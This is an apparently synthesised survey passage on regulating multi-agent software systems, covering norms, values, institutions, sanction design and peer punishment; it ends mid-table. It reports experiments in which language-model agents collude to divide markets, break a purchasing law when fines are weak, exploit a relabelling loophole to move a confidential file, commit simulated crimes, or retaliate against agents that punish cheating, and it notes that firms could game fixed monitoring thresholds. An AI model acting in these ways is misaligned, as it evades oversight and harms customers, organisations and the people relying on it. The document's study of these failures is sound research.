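# Regulating software agents that disagree about ethics: norm enforcement, reputation and collective decisions

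## Software agents, norms and ethical disagreement

A software agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Such agents trade on markets, schedule meetings, monitor patients at home and negotiate purchases, often alongside agents that other people built. Computer scientists call a group of interacting agents a multi-agent system. Many of these systems are open, meaning that outsiders may send agents into them, so the agents may not agree on which actions are right. Research on regulating such agents draws on law, moral philosophy and the theory of collective choice. It covers how to hold agents with different ethics to common rules, how they can judge and trust one another, and how they can make decisions together.

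### Agents and their motives

In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) require that an artificial agent be able to communicate with others and act autonomously. They were the team behind ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents. By autonomy they mean more than automation. A washing machine runs through the same steps in the same order, whereas a scouting robot has to adapt to terrain that nobody described to it beforehand. They add that a human operator still supervises every autonomous system at some level.

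The classical way to build an agent is the belief-desire-intention design. Beliefs hold the agent's information about the world, desires are the states of affairs it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Each is an explicit component that a programmer can inspect. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, illustrate the benefit with a program that books flights. Because its goal is explicit, the program can determine when to give up. It stops once it has searched every sensible route from Amsterdam to Paris, rather than buying a ticket via Rome.

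A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its choices. It typically has no explicit store of beliefs, goals or commitments, as Dignum and Dignum point out, so an observer has to infer its intentions from its behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses "stakes" to mean whatever an agent acts as if it cares about. Some stakes come from the prompt and last only as long as that text remains in the model's context. Others come from training, and developers discover them afterwards. In the paper's example, a firm's procurement agent is instructed to get a good deal, but its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has assigned a score to either aim. The paper also cites an experiment in which models chose between product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The models preferred texts by other language models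 more often than human raters did, although no instruction or reward favoured such texts. This preference probably came from training, but the experiment did not establish that.

Older belief-desire-intention agents are also opaque to their trading partners in an open market. As Boella and van der Torre remark in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, an agent's real goals and beliefs are usually private, and others can only infer them from what the agent does. But if trading partners ask, the owner of a belief-desire-intention agent has something to disclose, which may not be true for the owner of a language-model agent.

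### Norms

A norm is a shared rule that obliges, permits or prohibits an action in given circumstances. Norms have to be public, even though an agent's motives may be private. This section uses a case devised by Belloni and colleagues, in which an agent monitors a diabetic patient at home and reports the patient's eating and state of health to a remote physician. The hospital's norms might oblige the agent to report any dangerous episode, permit it to share the patient's record with the treating physician, and prohibit it from showing the record to an insurer. They may well not cover pharmacists. Whether the agent may share the record with one then depends on the default, which allows either everything that no norm forbids or only what a norm expressly permits or obliges.

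An individual alone in an environment can form habits, but *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, reserves the word "norm" for what regulates dealings between individuals. Norms, like money and ownership, are part of social reality. They exist because the members of a society jointly accept them, and every member remains physically able to violate them. Dignum and Dignum consider this possibility of violation central to norms. For example, everyone accepts that a driver will speed when his partner is about to give birth, and this exception shows the values behind the speed limit. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, so it also rules out such accepted exceptions.

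The norms discussed so far are regulative, meaning that they govern conduct that would exist anyway. The philosopher John Searle distinguished them from constitutive norms, which create the thing they concern, as the rules of chess create chess. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Boella and van der Torre use the example of a society in which a fenced field counts as its owner's property. A regulative norm then prohibits trespass on property and need not mention fences. If the society later wants to keep riversides open, it declares that a fenced field by a river does not count as property, and the prohibition stays the same. The society could manage with regulative norms alone, but it would have to write fences, rivers and every later exception into each of them. In the patient's case, a constitutive norm settles whether a remark about chocolate counts as part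 of the medical record. Two agents may accept the same rule about records and still disagree about whether it covers that remark.

Norms can also arise among language-model agents without anyone writing them. Anagnou and Salge therefore define norms by group behaviour, without reference to what goes on inside an agent. The group must show a regularity in its behaviour, and its members must keep that regularity in place, which requires that they can affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment. Similar groups in similar conditions must also be able to settle on different regularities. Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape have no norm of drinking there, since the landscape explains their behaviour. Trading firms that race one another for speed have no norm of doing so either, because competition pushes every such market towards the same technical limit.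 A country's convention of driving on one side of the road meets all three conditions.

### Values, moral rules and ethical principles

A value is something an agent holds to be worth promoting, such as privacy or health. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, express the difference between norms and values mathematically. An action either complies with a norm or violates it, but it can promote a value to different degrees. Norms thus work as constraints and values as objectives. If *v*(*s*, *a*) measures how well action *a* serves a value in situation *s*, the agent picks the action with the highest *v* among those the norms allow. An agent with several values needs some way of combining the scores, commonly a weighted sum. An agent without norms is a pure consequentialist that picks the highest-scoring of all available actions, while an agent without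 values has no reason to prefer one compliant action to another.

An agent's value system consists of its values, the weight or rank it gives each, and its view of how actions serve them. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, reviewed the psychological literature for the ETHICAA project and found broad support for the idea that people everywhere share much the same limited set of values but rank them differently. Some of the values psychologists list, such as justice, are moral, while others, such as power, are not. The review also separates espoused values, which people endorse to conform with social expectations, from values-in-use, which reflect their real priorities. The same distinction may apply to an agent's published code of ethics.

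A moral rule classes an action as good or bad in a situation, such as lying as bad or giving to the poor as good. A moral rule alone does not determine what an agent should do, because it may conflict with the agent's desires or other moral rules. The agent also needs an ethical principle, a rule for deciding which action is right given what is possible, desired and moral. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, mention a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. The theft may be bad under a moral rule but right under an ethical principle. Cointe and colleagues call the values and moral rules together a theory of the good, and the ethical principles a theory of the right. Two agents can therefore share every moral rule and still choose differently.

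### Following a norm and endorsing it

An agent can do what a norm requires without holding the values behind it. Sileno and Zurek call doing what the norm requires "following" and holding its values "endorsement", and they propose a scale for each. They grade following by comparing the agent's own norms, which may include habits and learned dispositions, with those of the group.

| Group's norms, for this agent | Condition |
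|---|---|
| Strongly acceptable | Agent and group accept, oblige and forbid the same actions |
| Weakly acceptable | The agent accepts nothing the group forbids, and forbids nothing the group obliges |
| Weakly unacceptable | The agent accepts something the group forbids, or forbids something the group obliges, but none of its own duties is forbidden |
| Strongly unacceptable | The group forbids something the agent holds to be its duty |

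How strongly an agent endorses a norm depends on its values, each of which has a minimum acceptable level. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action meets every minimum, weakly acceptable if it meets only some, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none. If the hospital obliges the monitoring agent to report, and reporting serves health well but falls below the agent's minimum for privacy, the agent endorses the norm only weakly. It may still report, and its activity log would then look the same as that of an agent that endorses the norm strongly.

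Sileno and Zurek offer this as a sketch, and some of the gradings are debatable. A hospital is graded only weakly unacceptable if it obliges an agent to disclose what the agent's own norms forbid, but strongly unacceptable if it forbids a disclosure the agent thinks obligatory. A conscientious objector would hardly agree that the first is the lesser imposition. The scale for following also handles indifference poorly. An agent with no rule about records, for which everything not forbidden is acceptable, falls among the weakly unacceptable cases as soon as the group prohibits anything, although it could comply without acting against its own norms. Both scales also take the agent's norms and minimum levels as given, but in practice someone would first have to estimate them from behaviour for a language-model agent.

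### Four conflicts over one patient's record

Suppose the diabetic patient eats a box of chocolates and asks the monitoring agent not to tell the physician. If the agent hesitates, at least four conflicts could explain why.

Two norms may contradict each other. The hospital obliges the agent to report risky behaviour, but a data-protection norm prohibits disclosure without the patient's consent. If the patient does not consent, the agent must violate one of the norms. In Sileno and Zurek's terms, the two norms have no acceptable action in common, and inaction counts as one of the choices. The contradiction comes from the situation rather than the wording of the norms, since the agent can satisfy both when the patient consents.

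Even without the data-protection norm, the agent may have a moral rule that classes betraying a confidence as bad. In that case, the hospital's norms are consistent with each other, but one of them conflicts with the agent's own ethics. The agent can follow that norm without endorsing it, or violate it and risk a sanction.

The hospital may instead permit disclosure without requiring it, so the monitoring agent complies whether or not it discloses the record. The physician's assistant, an agent from another firm, requests the record because it ranks health above privacy. The monitoring agent ranks privacy above health and declines. Neither has broken a norm or departed from its own principles. They have different ethics, and they could agree on every fact about the patient and still disagree just as much about disclosure.

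A disagreement about facts can look just like this. Suppose both agents believe that disclosure is right only if the patient is in danger. The assistant has last night's glucose reading, which was alarming, and the monitoring agent has this morning's, which is normal. Each concludes that the other is behaving badly. Cointe and colleagues programmed a small example of this error with characters from the Robin Hood legend. Their Robin Hood agent believed that Paul was the only poor man around, saw Little John give money to Peter, and judged the gift unethical. The researchers then had it judge the gift again using Little John's beliefs, that Peter was poor and Paul rich. This time it judged the gift ethical, although its moral rules had not changed.

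In all four conflicts, an onlooker may see only that the agent did not send a record. Belloni and colleagues classify ethical conflicts by the parties involved: within one agent, between an agent and the principles of its system, between an agent and a human, and among several agents. This classification shows who has to take part in a settlement, but not what they disagree about. Belloni and colleagues also list possible responses, including a search for new data, which could end the dispute over the glucose readings but would not help resolve the one over privacy.

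### Individual and collective ethics

*Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), a later report for the ETHICAA project, defines individual ethics as the ethics embedded in one agent. It consists of a theory of the good and a theory of the right, which the agent can use to judge a given behaviour in a given situation. Collective ethics is a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides the choice of joint actions, whether the agents form a temporary coalition or belong to a lasting organisation. An organisation may state its collective ethics explicitly, as when a team of emergency robots has to comply with a code of medical ethics. Otherwise, the collective ethics comes from merging the members' own ethics, either by a set procedure or through their interaction. An explicit code can also serve as a condition of entry. For example, a hospital might give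 access to patients' personal data only to agents that comply with its code.

These definitions raise two problems. The first is how an agent should treat others whose ethics differ from its own. It has to form some idea of their ethics, judge them, and take that judgement into account when it acts. It may not be able to learn their ethics from observation alone. In the report's example, again set in Sherwood Forest, Little John holds that stealing from the poor is immoral, and Friar Tuck holds that stealing from anyone is. If Little John sees only that Friar Tuck never robs the poor, he cannot tell that the friar's rule is broader than his own. One agent may also disapprove of another that has no complaint in return. Anyone who follows Friar Tuck's rule also follows Little John's, so Little John has no complaint against the friar, but the friar has one against him as soon as he robs a rich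 man. The same is true of two monitoring agents if one never discloses a record and the other never discloses a record without consent. An observer could tell them apart only in a case where consent had been given.

The other problem is how a group forms its own ethics and how that ethics coexists with those of its members. Boissier and colleagues ask how to build, merge, split and enforce collective ethics. For example, Robin Hood and Little John notice that their ethics are similar and found the Merry Men. The Sheriff of Nottingham gathers agents that think all stealing is immoral and founds the Soldiers. Friar Tuck, who has a rule against theft, then joins the Merry Men, and the Sheriff may revise his opinion of the friar without having seen him do anything new. The friar might suspend his rule while he is a member or make an exception to it, or the Merry Men might change their collective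 ethics to accommodate him. If neither side changes anything, he can take part only in what both allow, which is giving to the poor.

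## Rules enforced by an institution

An institution is the set of explicit rules, roles and procedures that govern a society of agents. It can hold agents to a common norm while they still disagree about ethics, because it checks what they do rather than what they value. The hospital can block the monitoring agent from improperly disclosing a record, or it can leave the agent free to do so and penalise the agent afterwards. Either way, it does not have to convince the agent that health outranks privacy.

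Computer scientists worked on such institutions long before language-model agents existed. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, trace them to the social laws that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. A social law is a constraint that a designer places on every agent in advance, such as a rule that warehouse robots keep to the right. That rule prevents collisions but leaves each robot to choose its own route. Electronic institutions followed a few years later. They fix the roles agents can take, the "scenes" in which agents meet and the messages each role may send, regardless of how the agents work internally. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, describe two programs for designing and running these institutions. Designers specified an institution in ISLANDER, and AMELI then ran it, relaying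 the agents' messages and applying sanctions.

### From declaration to revision

Suppose the hospital declares that a monitoring agent must report any dangerous glucose reading to the physician within ten minutes. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues explain in *Regulated MAS* that an institution can declare a norm either when designers build the system or while it runs, as when two agents negotiate a contract and choose the norms that will govern it. The norm requires action only once it becomes active, which happens here when a patient's reading crosses the danger threshold. A particular agent is then obliged to report that reading within ten minutes.

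Next, the institution has to check whether the report arrived. Obligations are easier to monitor than prohibitions, because an agent that has done its duty usually has a reason to show it, while an agent that has leaked a record to an insurer does not. To detect a leak, the institution would have to watch every channel, which it often cannot do. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) deals with monitors that observe only some actions and must reconstruct the rest.

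If ten minutes pass without a report, the agent has violated the norm, but it may not be to blame, since the network could have failed. Noriega and colleagues therefore separate finding a violation from assigning guilt. A sanction can compensate the victim, discourage the violator from doing it again, or both. It may need further norms to back it up. In an example from *Governing Governance* (2017), a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine. If the passenger refuses, a guard must remove them from the train, a final measure that does not depend on their consent.

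The last step is to revise the norm if it works badly. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervising program that compares the agents' behaviour with both the current norms and the system's overall objectives, and decides which norms to change. Both comparisons are necessary because agents may comply perfectly with a bad norm. If the physician receives forty reports a night and overlooks the serious one, the threshold is wrong even though every agent complied with it.

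### Preventing violations or penalising them

Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with the distinction between regimentation and regulation. Regimentation makes it impossible for agents to violate a norm, while regulation leaves them able to violate it but gives them reasons not to. A bank's software can ensure that no account is overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. An institution can regiment whatever happens inside its own software but can only regulate the rest. The early electronic institutions relied on regimentation, so a forbidden message had no effect.

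Regimentation takes away agents' autonomy, because an agent that thinks a norm is wrong cannot disobey it and accept the penalty. It also makes the institution less flexible, since designers have to foresee every legitimate exception, but it works on any agent, whatever its ethics. Regulation lets agents choose whether to comply, so they can break a norm in an emergency, but some violations will occur, and the sanction comes only after the harm. It also requires a monitor that detects violations and a sanction that matters to the agent.

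Regimentation also depends on accurate records. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had language models plan how to handle a confidential file for an organisation called Alpha. A specialist at another organisation offered the higher payoff, but the file could leave Alpha only after approval or authorised sanitisation. One version of the institution checked each step against a permanent record of the file's original restrictions. The planners attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 of 384 episodes, and the check blocked every attempt. In 44 of those 51 episodes, the planner then finished the task legitimately.

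Another guard checked the file's current label, which a planner could change by an ordinary relabelling. The guard worked as designed in every case, but it let through 22 violations, all in the 96 episodes that contained the loophole. The model DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of these violations.

### Sanctions in NPL(s)

Regulating software agents requires a way to write sanctions so that a program can work out when they are due. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends the Normative Programming Language (NPL) to NPL(s) for this purpose. NPL(s) has separate rules for sanctions, so different norms can share a sanction and the sanction can depend on circumstances. Some earlier languages expressed a sanction as just another obligation, and others fixed it inside the norm it supported.

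A norm in NPL(s) has the form φ → ψ. When the condition φ becomes true, the consequence ψ follows, typically obligation(*a*, *m*, *g*, *d*). This requires agent *a* to achieve goal *g* before deadline *d* while the condition *m* holds. The obligation ends as fulfilled if *g* comes true before *d*, as unfulfilled if *d* comes first, and as inactive if *m* stops being true. Each outcome can trigger its own sanction rules, so a norm can reward compliance as well as penalise violation. A sanction rule has the form ρ → sanction(*a*, *s*), which assigns sanction *s* to agent *a* if the condition ρ holds.

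In the paper's example, an agent called alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If alice misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule produces a fine of 20. Another norm multiplies the fine by a surcharge of 10 and obliges an agent called bob to collect the 200 within two seconds. If bob fails, a further rule orders bob's removal from the system. Under regimentation, designers would have to anticipate every exception like the emergency condition, but here an agent can also violate the norm for a reason nobody foresaw.

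The program that interprets NPL(s) only determines that a sanction is due. Another agent or the environment has to carry it out, so removing bob requires an environment that can expel agents. Yan and colleagues divide the work among five capabilities. A Detector notices actions that norms regulate, an Evaluator checks them against the norms and chooses a sanction, and an Executor applies it. A Controller observes whether the sanction worked, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions. One agent need not have all five, and agents can also use them on one another, as the next section describes.

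Yan and colleagues applied the language to the control software of a laboratory plant that fills yogurt bottles. If a valve agent's bottles come out wrong and its image with the supervising agent falls below a threshold, it must correct its estimate of the flow rate. After three violations in a row, it must start a cleaning procedure. Yan and colleagues class both measures as punishments, but the measures work by repairing the fault, regardless of the valve agent's goals. They left the Controller and the Legislator out of the case study and assumed that every Executor obeys.

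### How large a fine must be

Unlike a repair, a fine works only if the agent would rather not pay it. Suppose an agent gains *G* from a violation, the institution detects and punishes violations with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. On average, a violation brings the agent *G* − *pF*, while compliance brings nothing. A purely self-interested agent therefore complies if

*pF* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G*/*p*.

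Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the same condition for colluding firms. The gain is the extra profit per round from collusion, and the penalty includes the expected losses from suspension as well as fines.

In an invented example, an agent gains 10 from a forbidden act and is detected with probability 0.2, so the fine must exceed 10/0.2 = 50 to deter it. If the agent also considers the act right and gives it a moral weight of 15 on the same scale, the total benefit is 25 and the fine must exceed 125. An agent that considers the act wrong, with a weight of −15, has a total benefit of −5 and needs no fine.

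| The agent's view of the forbidden act | Fine needed if *p* = 0.2 | Fine needed if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with weight −15 | None | None |
| Morally indifferent | Above 50 | Above 20 |
| Right, with weight 15 | Above 125 | Above 50 |
| A duty that outranks any payoff | No fine suffices | No fine suffices |

The same fine can thus be unnecessary for one agent, effective for another and too low to deter a third. The institution could set it high enough to deter the agents that most strongly favour the forbidden act, but this makes each mistaken fine more expensive. If the institution fines compliant agents by mistake with probability *q*, a compliant agent pays *qF* on average, and the fine deters only if (*p* − *q*)*F* > *G*. With *q* at 0.1, the indifferent agent's fine must exceed 100 instead of 50.

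Pierucci and colleagues prove that if detection is certain and the sanction is larger than any agent's gain from breaking the rules, no agent acting alone can profit by breaking them. Their proof relies on subtracting the sanction from a single numerical payoff. An agent that puts a duty above every payoff has no such number, so the institution can only make the violation impossible, exclude the agent or tolerate what it does.

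Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that announcing a fine can make an agent less compliant, a possibility the arithmetic also leaves out. They had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a law that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the law saved $2,400. When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely.

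Gemini's behaviour under the two fines fits the deterrence condition, but its perfect compliance without a fine does not. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. A weak fine may therefore be worse than none for an agent that already accepts the norm. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences between models mean little, but Gemini's drop in compliance is too large to dismiss for that reason.

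Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared sanctions with regimentation in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the language model Grok. The agents could punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In one study, regimentation, in which software refused these actions, kept crime at zero in all five runs. Five runs without enforcement produced 191 crimes. Five runs with sanctions produced 267 crimes when the chance of proving a reported crime matched police figures from New South Wales, and 260 when every properly reported crime could be proved.

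One agent, Anchor, committed 827 of the study's 917 crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. Anchor thus resembles the agent in the table that no fine can deter. The other agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof, as expected from the deterrence condition. These numbers are small and few victims reported crimes, so the study was a weak test of sanctions. In a later study that made reporting easier, a sanctioned agent typically committed its next crime within about one simulated hour.

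### Language-model firms in a Cournot market

An institution cannot always block a forbidden act, because the violation may be a pattern of acts that are each lawful on their own. A firm may produce 80 units for good reasons, and whether this is part of collusion depends on what its rival does and on what happened in earlier rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied this problem in an experiment published in January 2026.

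The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price of each product falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products over many rounds. Each firm could make up to 100 units per round and had a cost advantage in one product, which it could make for $40 a unit against its rival's $50. The firms saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes on their strategy, but they could not talk to each other. They could still collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that language models do this without being told to.

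The new experiment compared three regimes. Ungoverned firms received only their business instructions. Constitutional firms also received a fixed text that prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, but set no penalties. Institutional firms were subject to a governance graph, a public map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. The standings were Active, Warning, Fined, Suspended and Credited, which was for firms returning to good standing.

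A public file, the manifest, contained the graph, the evidence required for each move, the penalties and the routes back. An ordinary program called the Oracle checked the market data for four signals: simultaneous changes in output, an unusually constant similarity between the firms' outputs, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. Another program, the Controller, then moved firms along the graph and logged every move. A warning carried no fine. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could not produce for several rounds. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that reduced the fine by one level.

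The researchers measured collusion in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, so it is 0.5 for an even split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a firm's output across products divided by the mean, so it is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products. Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so the researchers compared each measure with its value in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

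In the earlier experiment's settings, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, which gives a CV of 0.27 and an HHI of 0.54. If they divide the market and make 80 and 5 units instead, the CV rises to 0.88 and the HHI to 0.89. The CV is then about 220% above the competitive level, an excess of 2.2. The researchers converted the excesses into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), and a CV excess above 1.5 was enough for tier 4.

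Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six model configurations. Three configurations paired a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired different models.

| Result over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
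| Mean HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean CV excess of the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If the regime made no difference, the probability of all six changing in the same direction would be 1 in 32. The constitutional text lowered Grok's mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The threat of penalties alone was not enough to make the institutional firms comply. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one of these measures or a credit-related enforcement step.

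It is less clear which part of the institution caused the difference. In every round, the institutional firms received a notice about their own standing and their rival's, and firms under review or penalty also received advice to "diversify across commodities". The constitutional firms received no such feedback. A regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the penalties added.

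The outcome measures are a further weakness, because the Oracle used versions of the same two measures to decide whom to penalise. Firms could learn to keep these figures low without competing. For example, if both firms divided each product evenly and held back output, they would be placed in tier 0 while their customers overpaid. Profits fell under the institution, but partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could exploit fixed thresholds, and that two firms without contracts or private information are a narrow test.

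They also conclude that prohibitions in a prompt do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. The file-transfer experiment by Abdullah X limits how far this generalises, because a detailed constitutional prompt there reduced violations from 46 in 384 episodes to none, and the planners never attempted a forbidden transfer. A shorter prompt still left 27 violations. The detailed prompt named a recognisable act and pointed to lawful alternatives, whereas the market constitution prohibited a pattern that emerges over many rounds and also told each firm to maximise its profit. That difference may explain the opposite results, although the experiments also used mostly different models.

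### Changing the agents and keeping the institution

If compliance comes from the institution, it should persist when the agents change. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated settlement whose inhabitants had duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. A central ledger enforced the rules by regimentation, checking every attempted act against the state of the world, recording valid acts and refusing invalid ones with a reason. The researchers first ran the settlement with conventional rule-based agents, then replaced all of the agents' decision-making with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

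The two kinds of agent behaved very differently. In a quiet week, the conventional agents completed 16 to 18 accepted acts per run, and the language-model agents completed 321 to 429. When another agent had reserved a resource, the conventional agents tried to use it about 41 times per run, while the language-model agents gave up after one to three attempts. Yet in all 24 runs of this comparison, the ledger rejected every invalid act and never accepted the same work twice.

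In a separate test, the conventional agents received false information about a nonexistent batch of ore. Agents set to trust the source tried to act on it between 838 and 963 times per run, and agents that accepted the information without any trust check tried between 885 and 993 times. Agents set to distrust the source never tried. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. The institution thus kept false claims out of the official record, but only the agents' own judgement could prevent the wasted effort.

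These results concern regimentation and do not show that sanctions would work equally well after a change of agents. The Cournot experiment is better evidence for that, because its sanctions reduced collusion in every configuration. Marsden and colleagues tried only one replacement model, with three runs per condition, and none of their agents had an incentive to look for a way around the ledger. All 2,581 of the language-model agents' claims to have completed a duty were true, so the experiment did not test whether the ledger could reject false ones.

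An institution's owner can also break its rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their simulated town among three organisations and let one of them host the software that enforced the rules. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The researchers then replaced the host with a shared record that each organisation checked for itself, and the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. However, the researchers had helped design the system behind this record, and the agents had no means of attacking it.

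## Punishment and reporting by other agents

The hospital cannot watch every channel through which a monitoring agent might leak a record, but an agent at the other end of the channel sees the leak at once. Agents can therefore do much of the enforcing themselves, either by punishing a violator directly or by reporting it to a platform that can remove it. In Yan and colleagues' terms, ordinary members of the society then act as Detector, Evaluator and Executor. No single host can corrupt all of these agents. But punishing takes resources that an agent could use for its own goals, and an agent may have reasons to accuse others that are unrelated to the norm.

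### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled punishment that also harms the punisher. In his norms game, 20 agents repeatedly get a chance to defect, meaning to break a norm for their own benefit. Each chance has a known probability *S* that any given agent will see the defection. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. An agent that sees the defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects whenever its boldness exceeds *S*, and its vengefulness *V* is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

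A little vengefulness is enough to deter defection. If *S* is 0.5, a defector facing 19 others expects to lose 19 × 0.5 × *V* × 9 = 85.5*V* points. That exceeds the gain of 3 once *V* passes about 0.035, so the deterrence condition holds even if agents punish only one in 25 of the defections they see. But an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes, while everyone shares the benefit, so agents that leave punishment to others score higher. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations, letting successful strategies multiply from one generation to the next with occasional random changes. Two populations ended up bold and unpunished, and only one had partly established a norm against defection.

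Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents could now also punish anyone who saw a defection and let it pass, again at a cost of 9 points to the target and 2 to the punisher, so an agent that ignored a defection saved 2 points but risked losing 9. He assumed that a single trait, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment, so that agents that punish defectors also punish bystanders. This avoided the need for an endless series of further norms, each enforcing the one before. With the metanorm, all five populations established the norm, although they had to start out vengeful enough. Researchers who later re-implemented the model and ran it for many more generations found that the norm could still collapse. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* (2015) adapts the idea to systems in which agents do not see every violation.

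### When the punishers are punished

Axelrod fixed in advance which act counted as a defection, whereas *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) let agents argue about it. Seven GPT-4 agents each chose whether to take a test honestly, which earned about 50 points, or cheat, which earned about 30 more. All of them then learned who had cheated and took turns discussing the scores. Any speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from an agent it named. Each agent's prompt set its boldness and vengefulness on a scale from 1 to 7.

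Groups that were high in both traits punished the most, but their ten runs differed widely. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater retaliated to protect the strategy the two cheaters shared. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and the group punished those who punished cheating. The agents said they did this because punishing cheaters disrupted order.

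Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but it is the reverse of Axelrod's, which penalises agents that tolerate cheating. These groups penalised agents that did not tolerate it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whom Anagnou and Salge cite, showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences, which makes the reversal less surprising. Peer punishment thus tends to support whatever most agents already do. An agent whose ethics are in the minority may be left worse off by enforcing them, and worse off still when the others retaliate.

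Two runs are little evidence, and these agents had been prompted to be bold and vengeful. In another part of the study, the agents had short personality descriptions instead of numerical traits, and each new generation inherited the descriptions of high scorers. Of five such populations, one ended up with many cheaters and two quickly eliminated them, so similar starting personalities could lead to different customs.

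### Who pays to punish

Would language-model agents pay to enforce a norm if nobody told them to be vengeful? Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens apiece and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's common pool. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ and the group has *N* members, its payoff from this stage is

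(20 − *c*ᵢ) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions)/*N*.

If all seven are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor, so each agent earns most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. Members of the sanctioning group receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on another member either adds 1 token to that member's earnings or deducts 3. If everyone in that group contributes fully and keeps the extra 20 tokens, each earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

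| Agents | Mean contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Near zero in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
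| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

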